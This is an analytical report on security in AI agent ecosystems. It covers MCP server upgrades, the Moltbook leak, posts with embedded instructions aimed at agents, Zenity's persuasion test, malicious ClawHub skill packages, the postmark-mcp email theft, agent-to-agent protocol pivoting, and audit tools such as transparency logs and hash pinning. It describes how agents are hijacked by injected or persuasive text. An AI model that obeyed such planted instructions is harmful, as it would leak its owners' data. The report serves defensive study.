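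In November, 549 servers revealed which format they understood. Of these, 400 (73%) answered only the old one, 123 answered both and 26 answered only the new one. The servers that accepted the old format also reported a version number:

| Version | Main change to the login rules | Servers reporting it in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None yet | 17 |
| March 2025 | First rules, based on OAuth | 103 |
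| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server | 65 |
| November 2025 | Permissions requested as needed | 338 |
| July 2026 | Check against mix-up attacks | 149, including the 123 that accept both formats |

Of the 523 servers that answered the old format, 120 (23%) reported a version that predates the rule on tying tokens to one server.

Upgrades were slow. Of the 422 servers that answered only the old format in October and could still be classified in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new format. Sixteen of those 27 were under a single domain, and excluding that domain lowers the rate to 2.7%. If upgrades continued at 6.4% a month, half of the old-format servers would still lack the new format after about ten months. At 2.7%, half would still lack it after about two years. Seventeen of the 27, including all sixteen under that domain, had demanded a login for the new-format request in October,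 so they may already have supported the new format then.

An old version number does not prove weak security. For example, a server that provides public weather data may not need a login. The version counts also cover only servers that responded without a login, and exclude another 275 that required one and did not reveal their version. Clients perform the mix-up check, so these figures don't measure how many of them do it. Clients have been slow to adopt MCP changes in the past, though. Wang and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which only 95 of 341 clients supported a connection method that MCP had introduced that March.

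Wang and colleagues advise clients to keep supporting the old format, since they would otherwise lose access to most of these servers. This is sensible for each client, but it gives server owners little reason to switch quickly. No MCP client is known to have put pressure on them as Google did on email senders, and there is no set date for retiring old versions of MCP.

### One cause, many copies

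Public code made it much easier for OX to find the common cause. Earlier researchers had each reported the weakness in a single product. OX could read one product's code, follow it to the shared kit, and then look for other products that used the kit in the same way.

The shared code had carried the dangerous default into all of those products, which is consistent with the monoculture argument. Heartbleed could be exploited with the same short message on every vulnerable server, but here OX's researchers had to study how each service handled its configuration and adapt their request to it. An attacker would have to do the same, which is another reason not to count each of the 150 million downloads as an easy target.

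Fixing the official kits would protect users more slowly than OX claims. OX writes that one change to the kits would "instantly" protect every product built on them, but each product's maker would have to adopt the new kit, and each owner would then have to install the updated product. If half of the makers adopted it within a year, and half of their users installed the update, only a quarter of users would be protected. The slow spread of the July 2026 version suggests that this estimate is not too pessimistic. Letta and DocsGPT could immediately protect everyone who used their own websites, but OX's advisory still listed the latest downloadable version of DocsGPT, and every version of Letta, as vulnerable.

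Disclosure counts also depend on where people look. Twelve CVE entries came from one team searching for one pattern, and they could equally be counted as one flaw in the kit or twelve in the products. The entries don't measure how often criminals have used the weakness, since OX's reports describe its own tests and name no victims.

Surveys that start from a list of servers better show how common flaws are. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public registry and found signs of a high-severity flaw in 11.1%. Checking a sample of findings by hand reduced the estimate to about 7.6%. The scanner must also have missed some flaws, so the true share could be higher.

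Other samples look worse. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes tests of 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026, which found 68 flaws worth reporting. Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth. But servers that require a login are harder to test, so the sample probably underrepresents them, and some of the servers without OAuth may use another kind of login. In Wang and colleagues' random sample, more than a quarter of the servers required a login.

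No public count, including these surveys, covers the private connectors that companies would write if MCP didn't exist. Programmers who build those connectors can also make the mistake of letting a user's text reach a command. MCP's 7.6% would be an improvement, despite its long public list of problems, if 15% of private connectors had a serious flaw, but it would be worse if only 3% did. Researchers could find out by running the same kind of scan on a random sample of private connectors, with the companies' permission and a promise not to name them.

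## Incidents on platforms and marketplaces that any agent may join

OX's evidence came mostly from its own tests, which can't show what strangers do to each other on an open platform. Moltbook, a social network for agents, and ClawHub, a marketplace for skill packages, provide better evidence. Both grew up around OpenClaw, the personal agent in the AgentWorm experiments.

### Moltbook's database

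Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are meant to post. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code.

Three days later, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a key to the database. Sites that use Supabase, Moltbook's database service, normally expose such a key and rely on rules that limit which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to every record.

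The database held about 1.5 million login tokens, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained unencrypted credentials for other services, such as OpenAI. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the last of four fixes was in place a little over three hours later. The early fixes stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records but still let them edit posts, which the researchers proved by changing one.

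This was an ordinary database error, which Wiz traced to a single setting. A forum with carefully vetted members would have leaked the same data with that setting, so open admission didn't cause the leak. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the error independently, so a criminal could have too. The researchers demonstrated that impersonation was possible, but Wiz describes no misuse by anyone else, and nobody has shown that impersonation happened.

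The consequences were less ordinary because Moltbook's users were agents. An intruder who rewrites a popular post on a normal forum can mislead its readers, but agents might act on the new text within minutes without their owners seeing it. Some agents had also sent each other credentials in private messages, so an error on one website could put accounts on others at risk.

The 1.5 million tokens belonged to about 17,000 human owners, who had 88 agents each on average. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and people could post as agents with a simple web request. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents over nine days, so most of the registered agents probably never did anything.

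### Hidden instructions on Moltbook

Anyone with an account could reach Moltbook's agents by writing something for them to read, even without access to the database. For *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts from the first three days, nearly half of all posts on the site. They counted 506 (2.6%) with embedded instructions aimed at agents. One account wrote 60 of these, almost all copies of a request for agents to upvote the post and follow another account.

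Riegler and Gautam call such techniques effective, but they don't show that any agent obeyed. They also don't explain how they identified the 506 posts or estimate how many were false alarms. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which used a larger collection from Moltbook, puts the rate at 10.07%. The site may have changed between the two studies, or the studies may have counted different things, so neither figure is a firm measurement.

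Moltbook's setup instructions encouraged agents to check in every 30 minutes and fetch the 15 newest posts. An agent that saw 15 different posts each time would read 720 a day. Even at the lower rate, about 19 of those would contain embedded instructions. If the agent obeyed one in a thousand of the posts with instructions, it would act on a stranger's instruction about every 53 days.

People were behind at least some of the manipulation on Moltbook. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most manipulative agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". Much of it looks like ordinary spam aimed at AI agents, so it would be misleading to describe Moltbook as a case of agents turning on each other.

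Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, ran a live test on Moltbook of whether agents would act on what they read. It began with two trial posts, of which one drew some visits and the other got no response. It then showed draft posts to its own agents in a copy of Moltbook's feed. These agents mostly ignored crude injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Story-like posts about improving how agents work together did much better, especially if they ended with an open question. The team then published many such posts on Moltbook itself, each with a harmless link to a page it controlled.

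Within a week, visitors from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries had opened the link, according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The number of agents may be different, since one agent can use several addresses. Opening a link is also normal for an agent, and some owners would have been happy with it. The test showed that a stranger can influence many agents at once. It is unknown whether the same agents would have sent out a customer list, because Zenity Labs rightly didn't ask them to.

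*Got a Secret?* (2026) summarises other Moltbook research in which social engineering (persuasion and deceit) worked far better than prompt injection. The two overlap, since a persuasive story can also lead a model to follow a stranger's instruction. A filter that looks only for obvious commands would miss social engineering.

Open admission made the Zenity campaign easy to run. Moltbook limited established accounts to one post every 30 minutes and suspended accounts for repetitive posting. A post stayed among the newest for only five to ten minutes, so one account could not keep a post in view all day. But accounts were free, and three to six of them taking turns could. If Moltbook had required approval for each account, the attacker would have needed several approvals instead of several email addresses.

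Even agents from the same laboratory can use a message board in unexpected ways. In July 2026, one laboratory's agents coordinated with each other through a shared board.

### Malicious packages on ClawHub

A skill package gives an attacker a better opportunity than a post, because the owner has installed it and expects the agent to follow it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing one on ClawHub required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a large attack campaign there, now known as ClawHavoc. The attackers gave their packages names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. *ASTELD* (2026) describes one version of the attack, in which the attackers used a fake error message to get the user to paste in a command. The command installed a program that steals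 passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

This campaign probably did harm. Fortune (2026) reported that 14 fake trading tools infected computers and that one of the tools reached ClawHub's front page. But the published figures are counts of packages, so they don't show how many people lost passwords or money.

Much of the campaign also had little to do with agents. Using a fake error message to get a person to paste a command is an old trick that doesn't require a language model. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious packages from ClawHub and found that most were "conventional malware wearing an agent delivery frame". A few were specific to agents. Two, for example, rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals, which ordinary software doesn't have.

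ClawHub is the strongest evidence so far that open admission leads to attacks that prior approval would have prevented. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious packages to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. (*ASTELD* gives 354 for the most prolific attacker.) A limit of five packages per new account would have held those twelve accounts to 60 packages, but the attackers could have opened 237 accounts instead, so a limit alone would only have slowed them. A reviewer who opened each package would have done better, since most contained familiar malware. Some would still have got through, as malware occasionally does in the phone app stores that Apple and Google review.

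ClawHub's openness also helped expose the campaign. Koi could download every package without asking permission, and it published its findings within about a week of starting. On a private marketplace, only the operator could have run that audit.

### How common malicious packages are

Published figures for the share of packages that are malicious vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Koi's first audit found 341 malicious packages among 2,857. As the marketplace grew, the count rose to 824 among more than 10,700. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes the second figure as an update of Koi's audit, while *ASTELD* credits it to Bitdefender. The total of 1,184 comes without the number of packages examined, so it can't be converted to a rate.

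Automated scanners produce much higher figures. *Context Matters* (2026) compared several of them on ClawHub and on Skills.sh, another marketplace. By contrast, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counted only packages confirmed by hand.

| Count | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit of ClawHub | Behaviour such as installing malware or stealing credentials | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
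| Expanded count on ClawHub | Similar behaviour | 824 of more than 10,700 (about 8%) |
| Hand-checked packages from ClawHub | Severe behaviour that a person had confirmed | 76, with copies counted separately |
| Scanners on ClawHub | A warning from the scanner in question | 16.7% to 41.9% |
| Scanners on Skills.sh | A warning from at least one scanner | 19.3% |

The hand-checked figure is the safest minimum, but it isn't a rate for the marketplace, because the team didn't have time to review everything its tools flagged. The scanner figures count packages that look suspicious, which may include packages that read files and connect to the internet because their users want them to.

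*MalSkillBench* tested scanners on a mix of real and generated malicious packages, along with about as many harmless ones. A scanner from the security company Snyk caught only 28.7% of the malicious packages, but 93.2% of its warnings were correct. Another scanner, Skill Security Scan, caught 8.7%, and only 28.5% of its warnings were correct.

Even Snyk's 93.2% precision would not hold on a real marketplace, because about half of the packages in the test were malicious. The scanner wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. If 3% of a marketplace's 10,000 packages were malicious, the scanner would catch about 86 of the 300 malicious packages and flag about 200 of the 9,700 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten warnings would be false.

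Koi's 12% and the later 8% are the most useful rates available because they are based on specific harmful behaviour. However, the papers that cite them give no false-positive rate, and both figures describe ClawHub during an attack. They also depend heavily on a few prolific uploaders. If one person publishes the same package 600 times, the malicious share rises sharply, but the risk to someone who installs only a few well-known packages may hardly change. The share of installations that were malicious would be a better measure, but it is hard to obtain when attackers inflate the download counts.

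### A malicious MCP server

Known cases of deliberately malicious MCP servers are rarer. The best-documented one is postmark-mcp, which Koi Security reported in September 2025. Postmark sends email for other businesses. Someone unconnected with the company copied its MCP server's code and published the copy under the same name on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages.

The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. If the furniture maker's agent had used this server to send invoices, the publisher would have received a copy of each one, even though every customer received the right invoice.

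This almost certainly caused harm, because the theft needed no further step once someone used the new version. The extent of the harm is less clear. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that one in five was in active use. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and automated systems account for many downloads of this kind. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

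Open admission let the publisher use Postmark's name without proving any connection to the company. Checking who was entitled to the name could have stopped this. A one-time code review would not have stopped it, because the early versions were harmless, just as xz's maintainers had good reason to trust Jia Tan. The public code helped expose the theft because Koi could compare versions and point to the added line.

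There is no good estimate of how common such servers are. Kraishan's scan of the MCP registry looked for mistakes rather than malice.

Agents can, however, do more with their tools than they used to. Stein, in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that act on the outside world, for example by sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads. These figures suggest that a hijacked agent can now do more damage, though they don't show that attacks became more frequent.

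### Trust between internal agents

Even if a company admits no outside agents, its own agents can still receive outside text and may trust each other too much. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) reports on attacks that exploit this trust, which the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin described in October 2026. A hostile instruction enters one agent, perhaps through a web page. That agent passes it to a second agent as an ordinary request, and the second agent checks it less strictly because it came from inside the company. The second agent may also hold credentials that the first one lacks.

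Two of the flaws in Antipov's report are in published software. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to company data, followed web redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could use this to make the Toolbox contact machines inside the company's network, including the service that gives cloud computers their credentials. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other flaw, in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a query. It scored 2.7.

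Both flaws were real, but neither by itself shows that an agent working inside Google or Rapid7 followed a hostile instruction. Mohiuddin's attack chains show how damage could spread through a company, but there is no known victim. Open admission is not the cause, because every agent in the chain may have the same owner.

Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting because the attacker enters through one protocol, such as MCP, and uses the trust between agents to reach something available only through another, such as A2A. Whether it is new is open to dispute, and his own descriptions differ. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), his May preprint, presents it as "a new attack class". *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), his June draft for the IETF, calls it "a cross-protocol lateral-movement pattern" and mentions related work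 on pivoting within MCP.

There are good reasons to doubt that these types of attack are new. In 1988, the Morris worm spread by lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one captured machine to others that trust it. In the same year, the programmer Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing permissions the outsider doesn't have. The Google flaw is also a familiar type, and an attacker wouldn't have to deceive an agent to exploit it. IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and says that a remote attacker could exploit it without logging in.

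The best opposing argument is that the attack is written in plain language. An intruder moving between older systems usually needed a password or a technical flaw for each one. A sentence that arrives through MCP can pass through A2A unchanged, and it will register as a valid request in a defence that covers only one of the protocols. Protocol pivoting is therefore a new route for an old kind of attack, which is closer to the June wording than to the May one. The older defences still apply. Antipov recommends treating other agents' messages as untrusted, authorizing sensitive actions separately and restricting which addresses a server can contact.

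It is also unclear how many companies are exposed. Syed built a scanner for several of the underlying weaknesses but tested it only on servers set up for the purpose, leaving working systems for later.

### What goes unreported

Nearly all of these cases became public because a security company searched for them. Wiz, Koi, Zenity and Snyk sell protection against the problems they describe. Their findings can still be accurate, and outsiders have checked several of them, but a company that scans a marketplace and finds nothing has little reason to publish. Researchers also chose Moltbook and ClawHub when both were new, famous and growing rapidly. The rates from those weeks may be much higher than those on an older marketplace, or on ClawHub today.

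Vendors do not disclose every case. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack agents from all three companies and steal credentials. Each company paid him a reward, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from Microsoft's GitHub. None published a warning or a CVE entry, so people using older versions had no easy way to learn of the danger, and counts of CVE entries would miss these cases. Guan's attacks were demonstrations, but criminals could have used the same method.

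Open platforms are very hard to compare with closed ones. The share of malicious packages on ClawHub may be 8% or 12%, but there is no equivalent figure for the private marketplaces that companies run for their own staff or customers. Their operators probably know how many packages they have rejected or removed, and how many people had installed the removed ones. If a few operators published those numbers along with total installations, researchers could compare the harm per installation with and without prior approval.

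## Signatures, public logs and registries as means of audit

Koi Security exposed the theft in postmark-mcp by comparing one version of the package with the next. A company that uses a remote agent has nothing comparable to inspect. The furniture maker could read the whole A2A specification and still not know whether its haulier shows all customers the same Agent Card, or whether the agent behind the card is still the one it tested last month. Signatures, public logs and registries give outsiders some means of checking this while a system is running.

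### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency, which engineers created after the DigiNotar break-in, is the best working example of auditing through public logs. Its transparency logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can read the logs, and nobody can secretly alter or remove an entry.

transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains how a certificate enters the logs before it is final. The certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, then makes a "precertificate", which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, and Chrome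 and Safari reject certificates with fewer than two timestamps.

The logs use hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing the data changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different certificates with the same hash. A log hashes each certificate, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. The operator signs this final hash, called the root, which depends on every certificate in the log.

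An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the log without anyone having to download the rest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven certificates. To check the fourth, a reader needs three hashes from the operator:

1. The reader hashes the fourth certificate and combines the result with the hash of the third.
2. The reader combines that with the joint hash of the first and second.
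3. The reader combines that with the joint hash of the fifth, sixth and seventh.

If hashing the certificate with the hashes in the proof produces the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of certificates the log can hold, so 20 hashes of 32 bytes each (640 bytes in total) are enough for about a million certificates (2²⁰). Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* lists a log with about 1.5 billion entries, for which a proof needs at most 31 hashes.

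A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had four certificates yesterday and has seven today. Yesterday's root was the joint hash of the first four, so the operator only needs to supply the joint hash of the three new ones. Hashing the two together should give today's root, but won't if the operator has changed or deleted an old entry.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the victim and the other to the domain's owner. Each version would pass these tests. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, at least until readers have a good way to compare what they were shown. Requiring timestamps from two logs helps if different companies run them. Browsers usually accept the timestamp, which is only the operator's promise to log the certificate, and leave checking the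 proofs to others. A draft from an IETF working group would put the inclusion proof in the certificate itself.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A log can't detect false certificates, so domain owners rely on monitors, which are services that download new entries and send alerts. Companies, volunteers and domain owners can run monitors.

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said that its staff had entered the wrong address while running internal tests.

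All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates both a log and a monitor, but its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It also had too many legitimate certificates to check by hand, and had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Fina revoked nine of the twelve over those eighteen months, five of them within about half an hour, but Cloudflare still didn't find out about the certificates.

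Someone posted about the certificates on a discussion site on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled two reports sent through its official channel. It began to act only after Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it.

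Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key and a way to divert traffic, such as the routing hijack that Unmitigated Risk (2025) describes. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default.

The case supports public logs, because without them Cloudflare might never have learned of the certificates. It also shows the same weakness as Heartbleed, where anyone could have read the code but hardly anyone did. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky because most DNS programs don't require logging, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs and those programs would still have accepted them. Browsers are stricter. The operator of a monitoring service reports on agwa.name that 16 authorities made mistakes while moving to new log formats, and that some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates.

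Even good monitoring would not have prevented a false certificate's first use. Suppose a log publishes an entry after an hour, the monitor checks every hour, and the software maker takes nine hours to respond, as Microsoft did. An attacker then has up to eleven hours. That is far less than eighteen months, but an agent can send out a customer list in seconds.

### Using a signed Agent Card as evidence

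According to the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, a client checks the signature on an Agent Card by first putting the card's text into a standard order and format, so that harmless differences in spacing don't matter. It then fetches the key identified in the signature and uses it to check the signature against the formatted text.

AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and checking as separate options, so the haulier could sign every card it publishes while the furniture maker's agent never checks one. Other software may make checking impossible. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines a version of the card with five fields, none of which is for a signature. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a website-testing service, describes a check for cards signed with example keys copied from published standards. Anyone can look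 up the private halves of those keys, so a stranger could produce a card with a mathematically valid signature.

Unlike a login, a signed card lets the furniture maker keep a copy that shows the haulier offered customs clearance, even if the haulier later denies it. The signature doesn't show that the card is current, since an attacker could supply an old card whose signature is still valid. The haulier could also sign different cards for different customers, who would find out only by comparing their cards. A public log of cards would help with both problems, and would also let the haulier find any card that a thief had signed with its key.

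### Registries and naming services

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, with no guarantee that its data would be preserved (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its documentation still calls it a preview and warns that the data may be reset, so it is a directory, not a transparency log. StackOne, a software company, counted just over 23,700 servers in the registry on 20 August 2026. The registry stores descriptions of servers, whose code is hosted on services such as npm.

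The registry checks who controls a name. The owner of example.com can publish under names that start with "com.example" after placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. Someone without a domain can log in through GitHub and publish under a name such as "io.github.alice/weather-server". A publisher must now be an owner of a GitHub organisation to use its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's servers.

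According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the registry also checks inside an npm package for a matching server name. This stops publishers from listing somebody else's package as their own.

These checks would have made the postmark-mcp theft harder, but not impossible. The thief could not have used a name under Postmark's domain, but he could have copied the code, put a matching name inside his copy and published it as "io.github.someone/postmark-mcp". The registry would have correctly recorded that "someone" published it. This record protects a user who reads the first half of the name and knows what it should be.

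GitHub keeps a more selective registry. Its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to complete the open registration first and then ask by email to be added to GitHub's registry.

The domain seller GoDaddy launched an Agent Name Service for AI agents in February 2026, according to TechAfrica News' *GoDaddy Launches Agent Name Service to Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026). The service is closer to Certificate Transparency than the MCP Registry is. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, an owner registering an agent proves control of a domain, receives two certificates and adds records to the DNS. The agent becomes active once the service writes an entry in its transparency log.

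*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Narajala, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes two certificates. An ordinary web certificate identifies the domain, and the other identifies a particular version of the agent. The aim is to deal with agents that change after an audit, since an agent's certificate and address can stay valid when "the code behind it is no longer what was audited."

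The log would show whether the haulier had registered a new version, but it would show nothing unusual if the haulier changed the code and kept the old version number. In an earlier version of the draft, the IETF contributors therefore claim only to prove "which version was declared and when".

### Pinning a tool to its hash

A client can detect some changes without a registry. When the furniture maker approves a stock-checking tool, its software can save a hash of the tool's name, description and list of inputs. It then recalculates the hash each time the server sends its list of tools. If the description now contains an instruction to include the customer list with every request, the hash no longer matches, and the software can block the tool until someone reads the new text.

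The same method works on an installed package. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend it against what they call a "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a useful agent, waits for approval and then changes it. They advise owners to pin a version or hash and approve newer versions only after checking them. The two kinds of hash catch different things:

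| What happens after approval | Hash of the description | Hash of the package |
|---|---|---|
| A remote tool's description gains a hostile instruction | Detected | Nothing to hash |
| A local tool's code changes and its description stays the same | Missed | Detected |
| A remote tool's code changes and its description stays the same | Missed | Nothing to hash |
| An unchanged tool returns hostile text from a web page | Missed | Missed |

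Postmark-mcp belongs in the second row. A description hash would have matched before and after the theft began, because the tool still sent email as described. A package hash would have kept the furniture maker on the earlier, harmless version. The furniture maker would then have needed someone to read version 1.0.16 carefully enough to notice one added line.

Pinning also doesn't help if the first version of a tool is malicious, because the hash only ensures that the owner keeps running that version. Frequent alerts are another problem. An owner with 50 tools whose makers each revise a description once a month would receive 600 alerts a year, nearly all about harmless edits, and would probably start approving them unread. Budzyn and colleagues add that examining code can't prove it safe, so owners should also watch what an approved agent does.

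### Two proposals for a fuller record

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, want agents to carry much more evidence about themselves. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. Someone who stole the operator's login still couldn't claim that the agent came from another developer.

InterSAGE also limits what two agents may do together. The permissions for a session are

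S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

where S_A and S_B are the signed limits of the two agents, S_policy is what the local rules allow, and ∩ means that only permissions in all three sets survive. Say the furniture maker's agent may check stock, book transport and send documents, while the haulier's may book transport, send documents and file customs forms. Even if a careless administrator sets the local rules to allow everything, the session permits only booking transport and sending documents.

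Each agent would keep a signed record of its actions, with every entry containing the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry would break the chain from that point on. A protected component would hold the signing key, so a hijacked model couldn't rewrite the history. But removing the latest entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, so an owner could hide yesterday's actions by handing over a record that ends the day before. Publishing the latest hash at regular intervals would expose this, though Zou and colleagues suggest doing so only for users who want stronger guarantees.

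Zou and colleagues did not test the design, and they leave formal verification, speed measurements and trial attacks to later work. Their argument for its main security properties is informal, although they write that they "prove" them. The argument assumes that the central agent registry is honest and that the protected component never signs anything it shouldn't.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for MCP. Every user, agent, tool and data source would need an entry in a "Trusted Component Registry" before taking part. Each tool call would leave a signed record of the requester, the delegation chain, the policy decision and a summary of the result. If every participant cooperated, these records would preserve information that A2A loses when one agent passes a task to another.

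The evidence for SMCP is one worked example and a table that matches 26 risks to parts of the design. Hou and colleagues give no measurements, and some entries in the table overstate what the mechanism can do. For example, they expect policy checks to keep injected text from causing undesired behaviour, but a policy can only block actions that it forbids. In their sample record, the tool service signs the record itself, so a dishonest tool could sign a false account of its own work. The signature would prove only that nobody had altered the account afterwards.

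### Accurate records of a hijacked agent

Suppose all these measures are in place, and the haulier's agent reads a poisoned web page that tells it to ask for the furniture maker's customer list. The haulier's card is genuine, its name is registered and its code has not changed. Sending documents is within the session's limits. The log records the request and the reply accurately.

Zou and colleagues put hijacked agents outside InterSAGE's scope, since a hijacked agent misuses powers that it really has. That is a fair boundary for an identity system, but it excludes the attack that most distinguishes agents from older software. Isolation is more effective against this attack, as the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm showed. A log would still help investigators afterwards to find the other agents that the hijacked one had contacted.

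The furniture maker also couldn't see the cause of the request, because A2A agents keep their internal work hidden from each other. A complete record of their messages would show that the haulier's agent asked for the list, but not that it was following instructions on a web page.

Secure hardware can partly solve the problem of changed code on a remote service. Some processors can sign a statement about which program they have loaded, and InterSAGE would typically use such hardware to protect its keys. The furniture maker could then learn that the haulier was running the audited program, if the haulier agreed to use the hardware and let customers check the statement. But even the audited program, with the same model, can follow a hostile instruction after behaving well earlier.

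### Gatekeepers

A compulsory registry gives its operator the power to decide who may do business. Under SMCP, an unregistered tool couldn't take part. A small developer could wait weeks for approval, and an operator that sold its own agents would have a reason to delay its rivals.

How serious the gatekeeper problem is depends on what the registry checks. Anyone with a GitHub account or a cheap domain name can meet the MCP Registry's requirements, and no one has to judge the developer's work. Lists like GitHub's, where somebody decides on each request, give their operators the power to exclude developers. That case-by-case review could also have kept out much of ClawHub's malware, so a registry can't offer the full benefit of vetting without giving someone the power to exclude.

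Supporters of transparency logs reply that a central operator is less dangerous when outsiders can check it. On its blog, transparency.dev argues that an operator has to answer for every entry, because users accept only what is in the log. This helps against an operator that secretly inserts a false key for one victim, but it doesn't help a developer whose application the operator rejects, since a refusal leaves no entry. An operator could also log applications and reasons for refusal, which would at least let outsiders look for a pattern.

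Several registries would give each gatekeeper less power and avoid reliance on a single central registry, whose compromise would be catastrophic, as Zou and colleagues note. But if every agent accepts every registry, an attacker needs to deceive only the most careless one. Certificate authorities already have this problem, as Fina showed. Browser makers limit it by choosing which authorities to trust, which makes them gatekeepers too.

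### Private data in public logs

Certificate logs already reveal information that companies would prefer to keep private. A certificate for a new product's website can disclose the product's name before its launch. Some DigiCert customers used to avoid this by opting out of logging. DigiCert ended the option on 1 June 2026, ahead of a Chrome rule that requires authorities to log every certificate. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* warns that this logging makes the names of internal systems permanently public.

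Records of agents' actions would reveal much more. The sample record in *SMCP* contains a user's identifier and three months of a fictional company's revenue and order numbers, and the matching tool description requires such records to be kept for at least 365 days. Someone who stole a year of these records might get all the data they wanted without breaking into another system.

A furniture maker could keep its records private and publish only a hash of each one. In a dispute, it could show the relevant record to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the record. A rival could guess a short record by hashing "forty chairs to Lyon" and thousands of similar phrases until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. Rivals could still count the entries and see how busy the company was.

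Budzyn and colleagues take a similar approach. Their permanent ledger would hold public keys and lists of revoked credentials, while the credentials themselves, which may contain personal data, would stay with their holders.

Agent Cards raise the same concern on a smaller scale. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) argues that a card shows everyone all of an agent's abilities and makes the agent easy to track. Under its proposal, the haulier could prove to the furniture maker that it carries furniture without revealing its work for a defence company. InterSAGE does not yet offer this selective disclosure, so an agent using InterSAGE shows the other side its full identity card. Selective disclosure does, however, make public monitoring harder, because people cannot report a false claim in a part of the card they never see.
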